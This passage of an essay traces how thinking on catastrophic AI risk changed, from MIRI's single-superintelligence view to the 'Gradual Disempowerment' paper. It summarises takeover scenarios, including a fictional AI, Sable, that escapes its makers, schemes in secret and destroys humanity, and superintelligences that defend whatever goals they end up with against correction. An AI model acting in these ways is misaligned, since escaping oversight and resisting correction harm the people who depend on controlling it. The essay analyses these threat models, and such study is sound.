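The institute continued to describe the danger as a single event. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 term for runaway self-improvement. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

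Yudkowsky later extended the argument to cover several superintelligences. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he imagined twenty with different goals and expected them to cooperate and leave humanity out, which develops his 2008 worry about legal systems. On this view, the number of agents matters much less to people, who lose either way. The argument assumes that the twenty can make binding agreements. If they can't, they would compete as in Hanson's frontier and Moravec's ecology.

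In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, kept the focus on a single agent. In their story, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it, works in secret, and eventually destroys humanity. In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped that programmers would choose a good goal and that the AI would preserve it. He and Soares now see stable goals as a danger. They argue that companies grow AIs by training them instead of designing them, so nobody chooses the goals, and a superintelligence would defend whatever strange goals it ended up with.

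The book uses evolution as an analogy for training. Natural selection favoured people who had children, yet people invented contraception. In the same way, they argue, training for good behaviour need not produce a mind that wants to behave well. This argument is about how one mind gets its goals and has little to do with competition between finished minds.

The institute's proposed remedy changed most. *Creating Friendly AI* rated both regulation and relinquishment of the technology negatively. Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to agree on a worldwide halt and to enforce it by force if necessary. The institute, which set out to build the first superintelligence, now proposes something like the Terrans' policy, but with treaties instead of purges. Its plan depends on law, voters and rival states, which the Sysop was supposed to make unnecessary.

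### Losing control without a takeover

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Duvenaud and three other researchers published *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper describes a catastrophe in which machines become better and cheaper than people at one task after another. It doesn't require a decisive lead or stable goals, and no AI has to escape, plot or want power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people partly because of elections and consumer choice, but also because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture spreads through human minds, so an idea that destroys the people who hold it tends not to last. AI could remove each of these dependencies. To use illustrative figures, a general strike would stop a country where people produce 90 per cent of output, but the government could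 ignore a strike where they produce 5 per cent. Governments that live on oil revenue already have less need to please the people they rule.

These losses could reinforce each other. Companies that need few workers could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and governments that no longer rely on wage taxes would have less reason to resist them. AIs could come to produce much of what people read and watch, including material about AI. At every step, a company or country that kept people in charge out of principle would fall behind one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody intended it.

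"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, includes nearly everything the institute had dropped: many agents, wages, markets, voters, change over years or decades, and selection for whatever grows. Moravec had described much of this in 1993, including companies that could influence the people who vote on corporate taxes. He relied on those votes to keep pensions paid. Kulveit and colleagues ask why votes would still have power once nobody needs the voters.

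The obvious objection is that people would have AIs too. If every citizen had a loyal adviser far cleverer than any politician, citizens would see the danger coming and could organise against it. But people can see a danger and still be unable to stop it, as when fishermen watch their own fishery collapse. Each country might understand that handing decisions to machines is risky and still do it because its rivals are doing it. Loyal advisers would make agreements easier to draft and check, though, and that might be enough. The claim that the loss would be irreversible is also stronger than the claim that it would happen. Voters who still controlled the police and the army could take a good deal back, so the critical step may be automating those two.

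Yudkowsky and Soares can regard gradual disempowerment as the lesser worry because a fast takeoff would overtake it before it had gone very far. But the institute's original solution, to make one AI want the right things, would not prevent it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, every AI might do exactly what its owner asks, and the owners, competing with one another, would still ask for things that leave people with less and less to do.
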